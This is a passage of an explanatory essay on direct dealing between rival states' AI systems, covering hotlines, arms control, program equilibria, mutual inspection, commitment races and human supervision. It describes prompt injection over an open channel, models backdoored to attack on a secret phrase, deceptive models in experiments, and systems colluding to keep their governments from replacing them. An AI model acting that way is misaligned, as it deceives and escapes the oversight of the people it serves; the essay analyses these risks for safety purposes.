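Stopping the exchange itself requires limits on the programs. A and B could each let their software block intruders only in their own networks, and require a person to approve any attack on someone else's. The first mistake would then not have reached B's server. Sisson's proposal would impose such a limit for the most dangerous targets. Neither these limits nor a phone call would stop a deliberate attacker.

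The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders in Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. Sisson told VOA that news of such an incident should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

### Will anyone answer?

Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998 and a separate military line since 2008. The military line reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Like the early warning of an intrusion, this was a promise to give up the advantage of surprise, but the Chinese had no way to check it.

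Other calls have gone unanswered. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that had drifted over the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says this happens because nobody in Beijing wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer, and because junior officers have little freedom to act by themselves. If she is right, better equipment won't do much to get these calls answered.

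A government can also cut a line on purpose. China suspended military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. This made the line unavailable during one of the disputes in which it might have been most useful. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the two sides agreed to restore the contacts in November 2023 but have used them little since. An incident channel outside the military might last longer. Triolo thinks it could stay useful when tensions are high if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

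The two militaries are trying to improve this record. They agreed in September 2026 to finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it. The published accounts include no commitment to answer within a set time, which would be the most useful addition. An agreement could also let a duty officer confirm that a message had arrived without responding to its substance.

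Connecting the AI systems directly would let them answer without waiting for superiors, so China's record on hotlines is sometimes an argument for doing it. But each system could still say only what its principal had authorised, and leaders who won't let a colonel speak freely to the Americans seem unlikely to let a program do so.

### Alerts between companies

Engineers at the company that built a runaway agent will often be the first to notice it. They could warn a victim without waiting for a government minister, and both sides would understand the technical details. In the Hugging Face incident, both the source of the agents and the victim were companies, so a government hotline would have added an unnecessary step.

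On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline for sending them, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign.

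A company also has reasons to stay silent. An alert may expose it to lawsuits, drive away customers or reveal how its models work. A company can also explain only its own part in an incident. If OpenAI told a Chinese ministry that an intrusion was an accident, the ministry would still want to know whether Washington had asked OpenAI to say so. Company alerts are therefore likely to work best when nobody suspects that a state ordered the incident. In a crisis between governments, they would mostly be useful for giving officials at home an accurate account to pass on.

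### Can arms control be adapted to AI?

Lonergan treats the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and so lowers the risk of accidental escalation. She points out that it isn't arms control, since it doesn't limit anyone's AI or change the balance of power, and has no means of enforcement or verification. One Cold War model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the Americans and Soviets tried to avoid miscalculation between their navies. An American commission on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

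Hotlines and incident notices can clear up misunderstandings, but they do little about a commitment problem. If China expected the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI, a notice about each accident would give it no reason to feel safer.

Some American experts therefore want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued for safety agreements that would somewhat constrain AI development in both countries, but a Brookings analysis objects that this treats a dialogue about risk as an arms control negotiation. Neither government seems eager to go further. Both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

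*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that binding limits would pose a harder problem because each side would have to check that its rival had kept them. Cold War inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will recommend a catastrophic escalation. Kahl adds that the same software may run in civilian and military networks, and that a drone with AI can look exactly like one without it. Negotiations are also slow, so a treaty might describe systems that were already out of date when it came into force.

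The paper takes seriously the view that arms control can do harm. A country that opens its systems to inspection may expose weaknesses, and limits could upset a balance of power that was keeping the peace. The treaty banning biological weapons has had no formal verification for decades, partly because so much biology has both peaceful and military uses, a problem that is probably worse for AI.

One of its suggestions is that each country should insist that its rivals keep humans in control of their weapons, even if it distrusts those humans. This would give A a selfish reason to care how B's drones work. It also proposes research into limits on the computing power behind military AI, because computing power is easier to measure than intentions and may predict danger more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, though nobody has tested the second claim. Such a limit wouldn't have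 helped in the dispute over the aircraft, where a system of any size could have read the same analyst's paragraph and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

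## Letting rival systems inspect each other and bind themselves

A promise not to attack is hard to believe, partly because nobody can see how the person making it will decide when the time comes. Software might be able to show the other side how it decides, which human negotiators can't do. With mutual inspection, each side examines the other's AI system instead of relying on what people say about it. In theory, this could help with both private information and commitment problems, but nobody can yet inspect a modern AI system well enough for this to work.

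### Programs that can read each other

Suppose A and B each choose once between holding back and attacking. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game about fear, except that a surprise attack is worth 5 instead of 3.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1, though both could have had 4.

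In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a computer program to choose for them. He used an old idea in computing, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program holds back if the other player's file is identical to its own, and attacks otherwise.

If both sides submit this program, both hold back and each gets 4. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither side has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. B can't attack while A holds back, because A's program holds back only if B submits the same program, which would also hold back. Mutual attack is still stable, since B can do no better than attack a program that always attacks.

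Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In this game, that minimum is 1. Some stable deals are therefore very unfair. For example, A could always hold back while B attacks with 75% probability, which gives A 1 and B 4.75 on average.

The rule is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment, which the computer ignores, would make the other copy attack. Rival governments are unlikely to write identical software, and if they did, a routine bug fix on one side could start a war.

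### Two ways to make the rule less fragile

One repair is a program that holds back only if it can prove that the other program will hold back against it. It searches every proof up to some length, so it doesn't matter how the other program is written as long as a short enough proof exists. If the logic is sound, no opponent can exploit the program.

Two such programs can both hold back even though each is waiting for proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under the theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs hold back". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and hold back, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable, so both programs do hold back. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends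 this to programs that can only search proofs of limited length.

An official who read two such programs could easily predict the wrong outcome. For example, a more trusting program holds back unless it can prove that the other will attack. Two copies of it attack each other, because the same argument now applies to the statement "both programs attack". When the trusting program meets the suspicious one, it holds back and is attacked. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this last result, which had been an open problem, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives other cases in which programs that look hostile cooperate, or the reverse, even though each can see exactly how the other works.

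The other repair uses simulation. With a small probability, say 5%, the program holds back without checking. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. When two copies meet, each simulated copy starts a simulation of its own, until one of them holds back without checking, after about 20 levels on average. The copy above it then holds back too, and so on up to the top. A program that always attacks can exploit this rule 5% of the time, but it scores only 1.2 on average, compared with 4 for holding back.

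*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that simulating each other gets harder with three players, because each simulation then starts nearly two more on average, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. But rivals may not have to agree on a method. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other.

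### Revealing a secret only to a side that can't exploit it

In the bargaining game over the strait, war followed whenever B was strong, because B had no way to prove its strength. Letting A's inspectors in might provide that proof, but B may have good reasons to refuse. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival doesn't know which, and won't risk a sneak attack because the consequences of a wrong guess would be too severe. But inspectors who came to assess the country's army would also discover the weak point.

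Suppose a sneak attack on B's weak point would reduce B's payoff by 15. If B is strong, it expects a payoff of 50 from fighting. If it lets the inspectors in, A will offer it 50 but also attack the weak point, leaving B with 35. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, A offers 20, and they fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. B's program first reads A's program, and reveals B's secrets only if A's program is bound not to exploit them. Suppose A's program is bound to leave the weak point alone and to offer 60 to a strong B and 25 to a weak one. If B reveals nothing, A's program offers 20 as before.

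| | Without disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| B is strong (40%) | War: A gets 30, B gets 50 | Deal: A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| B is weak (60%) | Deal: A gets 80, B gets 20 | Deal: A gets 75, B gets 25 |
| A's average | 60 | 61 |
| Risk of war | 40% | 0% |

Everyone does better with disclosure, and a weak B can't pass as strong because A's program checks what B reveals.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general version of this. Any possible outcome can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could expect when the others punish it. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing, so private information never has to lead to war. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the mediator had to allow some wars to keep weak sides from lying. That isn't necessary here because nobody can lie about what they disclose.

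The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each side must be able to verify what the other discloses, read the other's commitments and trust that they will hold. The sides must also start with the same estimate of how likely each secret is, and share a source of random numbers that neither can manipulate. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's institutions and AI systems don't meet these assumptions. They present the theorem as an upper limit on how well rational agents could cooperate without a trusted third party.

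They also wrote a program that implements the idea by simulation, for any number of players. It occasionally cooperates without checking, and if the chance of this is 1%, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The design hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is running, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in the real game.

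### What happens when language models read each other's strategies

Early attempts to read a rival's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models can often predict how a program will behave by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed 12 models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters, so it wasn't just relying on familiar names. Models were less accurate with programs that acted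 partly at random.

Newer models would probably do better, but the test used an easy question. A needs to know what B's system will do after a drone has killed two sailors. A program that never attacks a perfectly peaceful partner might still retaliate wildly.

In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their score without deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The deceivers took some advantage of the honest players but did not do much better than their opponents overall. The researchers then used the scores to simulate which type would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a more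 complicated game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers replaced both other types.

The main experiment had no version with hidden code, so it doesn't show how much reading the code helped. The programs read the opponent's code mostly in the first round, and later relied more on the opponent's past moves. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when neither player reads the other's code.

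Glass tested nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. In each encounter, one player decides whether to split 60 equally or keep it all, and its strategy can depend on the text of the other player's. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and judged which choice the deciding player's strategy implied. "Share only with those who would share with me" scored highest, at 59.1. "Always share" scored 48.1, and "always take" scored lowest, at 40.4. Two other models judged the same 81 encounters. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

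This is encouraging for mutual inspection because people could easily read the strategies, and models from two companies understood them in nearly the same way. But the scoring favoured cooperation, since receiving a share was worth about five times what a player gained by refusing to give one. By contrast, a surprise attack could be worth much more than a rival's cooperation.

Two of the best strategies also took from each other every time, even though each could read the other perfectly. One punished players who were generous to everybody, because their generosity helped exploiters. The other punished anyone who took from those generous players.

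Full inspection may not be necessary. Duclaux and colleagues gave simple programs partial information about their opponents, on a scale from 0 (a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces) to 1 (it knows exactly). When programs needed to be 80% confident before cooperating, none of the simulated populations fully cooperated at 0.47, but all of them did at 0.48. Programs that needed 50% confidence cooperated from 0.14, and those that needed certainty required full information. Better inspection might therefore achieve nothing until it passes some threshold, as with the accuracy of reports in the game over the strait. The threshold is this sharp only if an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs has a particular answer. These were also toy programs with no secrets to protect.

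Even vague information about an opponent affects language models, though not reliably. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models that were told how similar their opponent was to them, from 0% to 100%. The effect on cooperation varied greatly between models, and similarity was much less useful with more than two players.

Models also seem willing to bind themselves when software enforces the deal. In *CoopEval*, players could propose binding contracts or mediators and vote on them. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But no such software would enforce a contract between A and B unless both handed over control of their forces.

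### Why a real AI system is harder to inspect

The programs in the theory are a few lines long, while a large language model has billions of weights. A could have a complete copy of B's weights and still be unable to tell whether B's system would recommend an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could recognise commitments in each other's weights unless their developers had planned for it. Glass calls it hopeless in practice to prove how an ordinary program written by a hostile rival will behave, and proving this for a neural network is harder still.

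Testing the copy on invented crises would reveal only its general tendencies, and B could train its system to behave well in tests and attack when it sees a secret phrase. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter cheating only if the system can't tell them from real situations. They also proved that if each side can change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as in the game without inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would then attack.

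B might also show A one system and use another. Comparing the digital fingerprints of two files can show whether they are identical, and some commercial chips can certify which software they are running. But A would have to trust the chips' manufacturer and know that B had no other computers connected to its weapons. A would also need to see the instructions and intelligence that B's system receives.

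Even a perfect inspection of B's adviser would not stop B's leaders from overruling it, or from replacing it next year if the balance of power had shifted in their favour. To make the commitment binding, B would have to let the system act with no one able to overrule it. This would conflict with the human control that the American and Chinese governments say they want.

Inspection also exposes secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that A may be able to read B's private information directly from B's code before committing to anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that revealing source code may also be impractical, and that the two sides may build their commitments in incompatible ways.

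### Secure facilities and joint successors

One way to protect secrets is to build systems in separate parts, so that B can show A the part that contains its strategy without showing the part that contains its intelligence. This works only if the strategy is in the part that B shows, which is hard to arrange with a neural network.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest a secure box. A and B would each put a copy of their system inside, where the copies could read each other's full code but could not act on the outside world. Each copy would report only what its owner should do and whatever the other side had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. In the dispute over the strait, A could infer from the recommendation to offer B 60 that B was strong, but it wouldn't learn where B was vulnerable.

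Both sides would have to trust whoever built the box, though the box itself would not need to make decisions or mediate. DiGiovanni and Clifton have described the box but not built one. They point to existing methods that could help, such as secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Researchers have adapted this method to machine learning, but it would only protect the secrets, and the copies inside the box would still have to understand each other's weights.

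Another approach is to make the strategy readable from the start. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that the "programs" could be prompts that people write and a language model interprets. A and B could then each write down their strategy and have a model they both trust carry out the two strategies, much as Claude did for Glass. This seems the easiest version to build, since the parts already exist. But the written strategies would bind A and B only if both let the model's decisions take effect, and a hidden flaw in the model could favour one side.

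A and B could also build one successor together and transfer power to it. Each side would watch the training from the beginning, so it would be harder for either to substitute a different system. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two ways for developers to prevent conflict between their AI systems. They could build a single joint system, or they could build separate systems but agree on features of the training, such as the rewards and the kinds of opponents, so that the systems bargain in compatible ways. The Center thinks a joint system would be better for the world, but that developers may have weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

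Either plan requires the rivals to agree on whose interests count, and how much. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that it would be risky to leave this to more capable AI systems, because they might not agree on how to settle it. It thinks today's developers are better placed, since they don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. No rival governments are known to have built a joint system of this kind. Even if two did, neither would learn how to interpret the system's weights by watching its training.

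### The race to commit first

Better ways to make binding commitments could also make war more likely, because a side can bind itself to an aggressive demand. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the strait is worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Each then expects 40 from fighting. If neither commits, they split the strait evenly. But if A irrevocably programs its system to take 59 or fight, B's best response is to accept 41. If both do this before either can read the other's program, their demands add up to 118 and they go to war.

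Let q be the chance that B commits. Committing is worth 59(1 − q) + 40q to A, and waiting is worth 50(1 − q) + 41q, so A does better by committing as long as q is below 90%. There are stable outcomes in which one side commits and the other gives way. But if the two sides behave alike, each commits 90% of the time, and war follows 81% of the time. If each side could demand only 55, each would commit half the time, and the risk of war would fall to 25%.

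Rival systems benefit from reading each other's programs only if both do so before they commit. A program that ignores its rival can have an advantage, because the rival can't deter it and has to adapt to it. A system that reads the other side's commitments before choosing its own may therefore end up worse off.

Dangerous commitments can also arise without a race. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a system could learn in training to reject offers it regards as unfair, because this stops others from exploiting it, or could pick up the habit by imitating people. Ideas of fairness differ a lot, as shown by experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42% and 48%, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Two systems that had learned different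 standards could each be committed to rejecting offers the other considered fair.

A and B could agree that no commitment takes effect until both sides have read and accepted the other's. This would remove the advantage of committing first, and a secure box could enforce the rule on the copies inside it. But the box couldn't stop a government from committing to its demand before sending in a copy.

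## The case for and against direct dealing between rival AI systems

The obstacles to inspection and commitment are partly technical, so more capable AI systems might overcome them. The most ambitious case for a direct channel depends on this, because A's and B's systems would negotiate and enforce a settlement as well as exchange information. The first of its three premises is that wars happen because nobody can enforce the deals that would prevent them, and because each side hides things the other needs to know. The second is that capable AI systems could enforce deals and check hidden information. The third is that leaders would need to trust the systems only enough to prefer the deal to whatever would happen without it.

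### What an enforcer would add

A could offer B a yearly share of the shipping fees to withdraw its forces from the strait. But once A's navy held the strait, A could stop paying, so B would have little reason to leave. Under the proposal, both states would hand the missile batteries along the strait to an AI system with fixed rules, which would return them to B if A missed a payment. A program could in principle follow the same rule for decades, while a human guard might take a bribe or change his mind.

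Federations are the nearest precedent. The American states set up a common government that could enforce its laws on all of them, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for rules that bind everyone. Neither example is very reassuring about rivals. The EU's members have kept their own armies. Eleven American states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

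Enforcement also doesn't help when leaders don't want a deal, as with the governing faction in Powell's example, and hatred can leave less to agree on. The bargaining model assumes that each side cares only about what it gets. Suppose instead that A values each unit B loses as much as k units of its own, and B feels the same about A. If war costs both sides the same, the range of deals that both prefer to war is multiplied by (1 − k)/(1 + k). With costs of 10 each, the range is 20 wide without hatred, less than 7 wide at k = 0.5, and gone at k = 1. Hatred that strong may be rare, but much milder hatred would still make a deal harder to find.

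The second premise is open to question because neural networks are hard to inspect. A jointly built enforcer could contain hidden sabotage, and so could any tool for finding sabotage. Supporters of direct dealing can answer that verification need not be perfect, since governments have made treaties for centuries without being able to read each other's minds. Very capable systems would also have new options, such as joint custody of the enforcer's weights, so that neither side could change them alone. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

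### How much trust is enough?

To judge the third premise, suppose an enforced deal is worth 50 to A if the system is faithful. If the system fails, A might lose the strait and get 0, or the system might turn its weapons on A, which is worth −100. The table shows how likely it must be that the system is faithful before A should accept the deal.

| What A expects without a deal | If failure costs A the strait | If failure turns weapons on A |
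|---|---|---|
| An uneasy peace, worth 48 | 96% | 99% |
| War, worth 40 | 80% | 93% |
| A much stronger rival within months, worth 10 | 20% | 73% |

A needs much less trust when its other prospects are bad, and this is the best point in the argument's favour. But most crises don't end in war, so the first row will usually apply. A leader who believes the last row applies may also be tempted to attack.

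By the time such deals are possible, AI systems may already run much of each country's armed forces. A's own system could then fail with or without a deal, so the risk of that failure would be no reason to refuse one. But an enforcer shared with B adds a new risk, because B helped to build it. A's leaders would also hear about the deal's merits from systems that might gain power under it.

### War might come first

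Critics object that fighting could start before anyone has built an enforcer. As AI raises the stakes, a state unsure of winning the race might attack because it can't tolerate the uncertainty. Patell and Guest warn that fear of a decisive American lead could provoke extreme preventive action even if such a lead is technically impossible. One side might also win the race outright and have no need to bargain.

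Rapid change makes commitment problems worse, but it also gives states more reason to negotiate. If each year brings a 5% chance of an attack and a 10% chance of a deal, the attack comes first one time in three. If AI progress doubles both chances, those odds stay the same, but the attack or deal happens sooner. Progress makes war less likely only if it raises the chance of a deal proportionally more than the chance of an attack, and there is little evidence on whether it does. This is a reason to work on ways of making commitments early. Delaney lists these and transparency as two important ways to reduce the danger.

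### Would AI systems coordinate better than people do?

The idea that machines could make deals that people can't is older than language models. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. Trading requires the companies to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AI systems. By merging, he meant something like creating a third system to pursue the goals of the first two.

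The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that systems able to merge would not need such laws. He also argued that a system that lets humans shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with one that doesn't, or with one that does so differently. If he is right, the human control that Washington and Beijing both say they want could limit the deals their systems can make.

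Sceptics accept that AI systems may eventually coordinate much better than people, but doubt that this ability comes automatically with intelligence. They expect it to grow gradually and to differ between systems, so the systems might be only modestly better at cooperating than people when people first hand over real power. They would probably still rely on law, compromise and trade, because even the stronger party usually loses less that way than by going to war.

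Another doubt is whether the two sides could agree on who gets what. Both would prefer many different splits of the strait to war, but no formula for choosing among those splits is generally accepted. The line between bargaining and extortion is particularly hard to draw. Those who share Dai's view reply that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle. In a large company, for example, most people would gain if everyone gave up office politics, but nobody can enforce an agreement to do so.

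More capable systems may also be no better at trusting each other, because while they might become better at detecting lies, their rivals would also become better at lying. A and B could get around this problem by transferring their forces to a joint system a little at a time. If each hands over 1% at every step, a side that cheats gains only about 1% before the other stops. The hardest step is the last, when both old systems have to shut down and each side would prefer to go second.

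Machines have a clearer advantage in searching for deals. The dispute over the strait might involve 20 issues, such as fishing rights and patrol routes. If each could be settled in favor of either A or B, there would be more than a million possible deals. Two systems that knew what their principals wanted could compare all of them in seconds, whereas diplomats would have time for only a few.

### What could go wrong on an open channel

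An open channel would let B write directly to the system that advises A's leaders. B's messages could contain lies or instructions disguised as ordinary text (prompt injection), such as the fake administrator's command in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), think it highly likely that states and others will try to exploit exchanges between AI agents in such ways. A's best defence may be to have one system read B's messages and another give advice. The first would pass the second only a short list of B's claims, each marked as unverified. This should stop most disguised instructions, but it would not stop a plausible lie.

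Preventing rival AI systems from dealing directly wouldn't end the deception, though. The Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* describes a scenario in which officials rehearse negotiations against AI imitations of foreign leaders, built from the leaders' speeches, emails and phone calls. Such tools could make states easier to understand and crises less likely. But leaders who knew a rival could predict them might release misleading data, or accept a short-term loss in a trade deal, to make the rival's predictions less accurate.

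The channel could also leak secrets without anyone breaking in. If B's system answered honestly whether it would accept each offer, A's system could find the lowest offer B would accept, to the nearest whole number on a scale of 0 to 100, in seven questions by halving the range each time. A could then offer barely more than that and keep nearly all the gain from avoiding a war. B can tell its system to bluff or refuse to answer, but this makes the negotiation somewhat less precise. B can also withhold military secrets from its negotiating system so that it can't reveal them, but the system will then have less information about what B can safely give up.

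Another danger, the SIPRI researchers warn, is that attackers could use links between agents to spread viruses and disinformation or to carry out sabotage. A third state that wanted A and B to fight might send A a threat in B's name. Digital signatures would help by showing that a message came from someone who holds a secret key, but they don't show whether a person or a machine wrote it. If B's officials posed as its AI system, as people posed as agents on Moltbook in Mazarr's example, A could draw the wrong conclusions about how that system behaves.

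The systems might also make agreements that serve their own interests better than their principals'. According to the SIPRI essay, groups of language models have developed social conventions without central coordination, and agents interacting at scale might learn to bypass their safeguards or to collude. A self-serving agreement could still look reasonable. For example, both systems might recommend that neither government replace its system without the other's consent. This would have the honest purpose of stopping A from replacing a system that keeps the treaty with one that doesn't, but it would also protect both systems from the governments they work for.

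The best approach is probably to give each system a narrow mandate, have independent reviewers check the terms, and let nothing take effect until people ratify it. This works less well if the reviewers are copies of the negotiator, or if only the negotiators can understand the treaty.

People could lose influence even if the systems weren't plotting anything, because the systems might exchange thousands of offers before an official read the first one. A pessimist might compare people to the inhabitants of a land that two colonial powers want. The powers hate each other but can talk to each other much more easily than to the inhabitants. The historical record only partly supports this view, since colonial powers often fought each other, and how local peoples fared depended partly on which side they chose.

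A settlement that worked could also be very hard to change. It would reflect the balance of power when it was signed, and an AI enforcer would not grow old or lose an election. If the systems were loyal to particular leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could take everything for themselves and keep it permanently. Weaker countries might have no say. Starting with small agreements may not prevent this, because each success could make the next, larger agreement easier.

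Using an expiry date to remedy this problem would bring back the commitment problem. Suppose the deal lasts ten years, and both sides expect A's chance of winning a war to rise from 50% to 80% by the time it ends. By Powell's condition, B would then have reason to fight now instead of signing if war would destroy only a fifth of the prize. Limiting what the deal covers may be better. For instance, it could fix the number of missiles along the strait but leave each country free to change its government and laws.

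### Keeping people in the channel

Human supervision of the channel would reduce some of these dangers. Developers already use "circuit breakers", which call for human intervention when an agent crosses a threshold. But in 2025 the SIPRI researchers found no framework that required or enabled developers to test how their agents behaved with other developers' agents. They proposed neutral test environments where models from different companies could interact. A and B could use one to look for problems before a crisis.

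Under the strictest supervision, a human would approve every message. If each approval took 10 minutes, a 20-message negotiation would need more than three hours of approvals. That is much faster than most diplomacy, but too slow to stop two cyber defence programs that make 30 moves in 10 minutes. Approval keeps the messages precise as long as officials don't reword them. If they do, the systems are communicating through human proxies again. Officials who approve everything without reading it provide no protection.

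Messages could instead have a fixed form. Ten fields with eight options each allow more than a billion messages while leaving little room for disguised instructions. B's system could immediately report that aircraft were moving inland for their own protection. A would have no more reason to believe this than any other unverified claim, but another field could name the airfields, and A could check by satellite whether the aircraft went there. Fixed-form messages would be nearly as fast as unrestricted ones, but they couldn't express anything the designers didn't foresee, which probably includes most arguments and complicated bargains.

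The two governments could also let the systems talk freely and keep a full log. This would preserve speed and precision, but people could read the log only afterwards. If the systems exchanged 1,000 messages of 200 words each in a minute, an official reading 250 words a minute would need over 13 hours to read them. A log would still help to expose lies and settle who was to blame, and if each government kept its own copy, neither could easily falsify the record. An AI summary would save time, but officials would then rely on another retelling.

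Fixed-form messages seem best for incidents, where seconds matter and there is little to negotiate. For a larger settlement, the systems could search freely for a deal, with a full log, and give officials a draft to accept or reject. That would keep most of the precision of direct dealing, and a few days' delay for review matters little in talks that last months. But it gives up the enforcement that the ambitious argument depends on, because officials who can ratify a deal can usually abandon it later.

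### The dispute among AI companies

Competition could weaken this kind of supervision. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a business whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If human managers only slow the business down, they have a strong incentive to step aside. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it through a series of ordinary business decisions. Ball, who was giving his own views and not OpenAI's, doesn't consider this a positive future. An official who took ten minutes to approve each message would face the same pressure to step aside if a rival's system replied at once.

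A wider dispute about handing decisions to AI became public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

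Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if AI made better decisions. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

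Other company leaders had already spoken against a handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as writing on 22 November that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover "terrible". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Castro points out that the stated positions may be closer than the rhetoric suggests.

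None of these remarks was about negotiations between rival states' systems, and Amodei's distinction leaves that case unclear. Drafting a ceasefire is a specific task, but enforcing it for decades with control of the weapons is much closer to governing. All three leaders could probably accept a system that proposed terms for the strait. Giving that system permanent control of the missiles is harder to reconcile with what they said in November.
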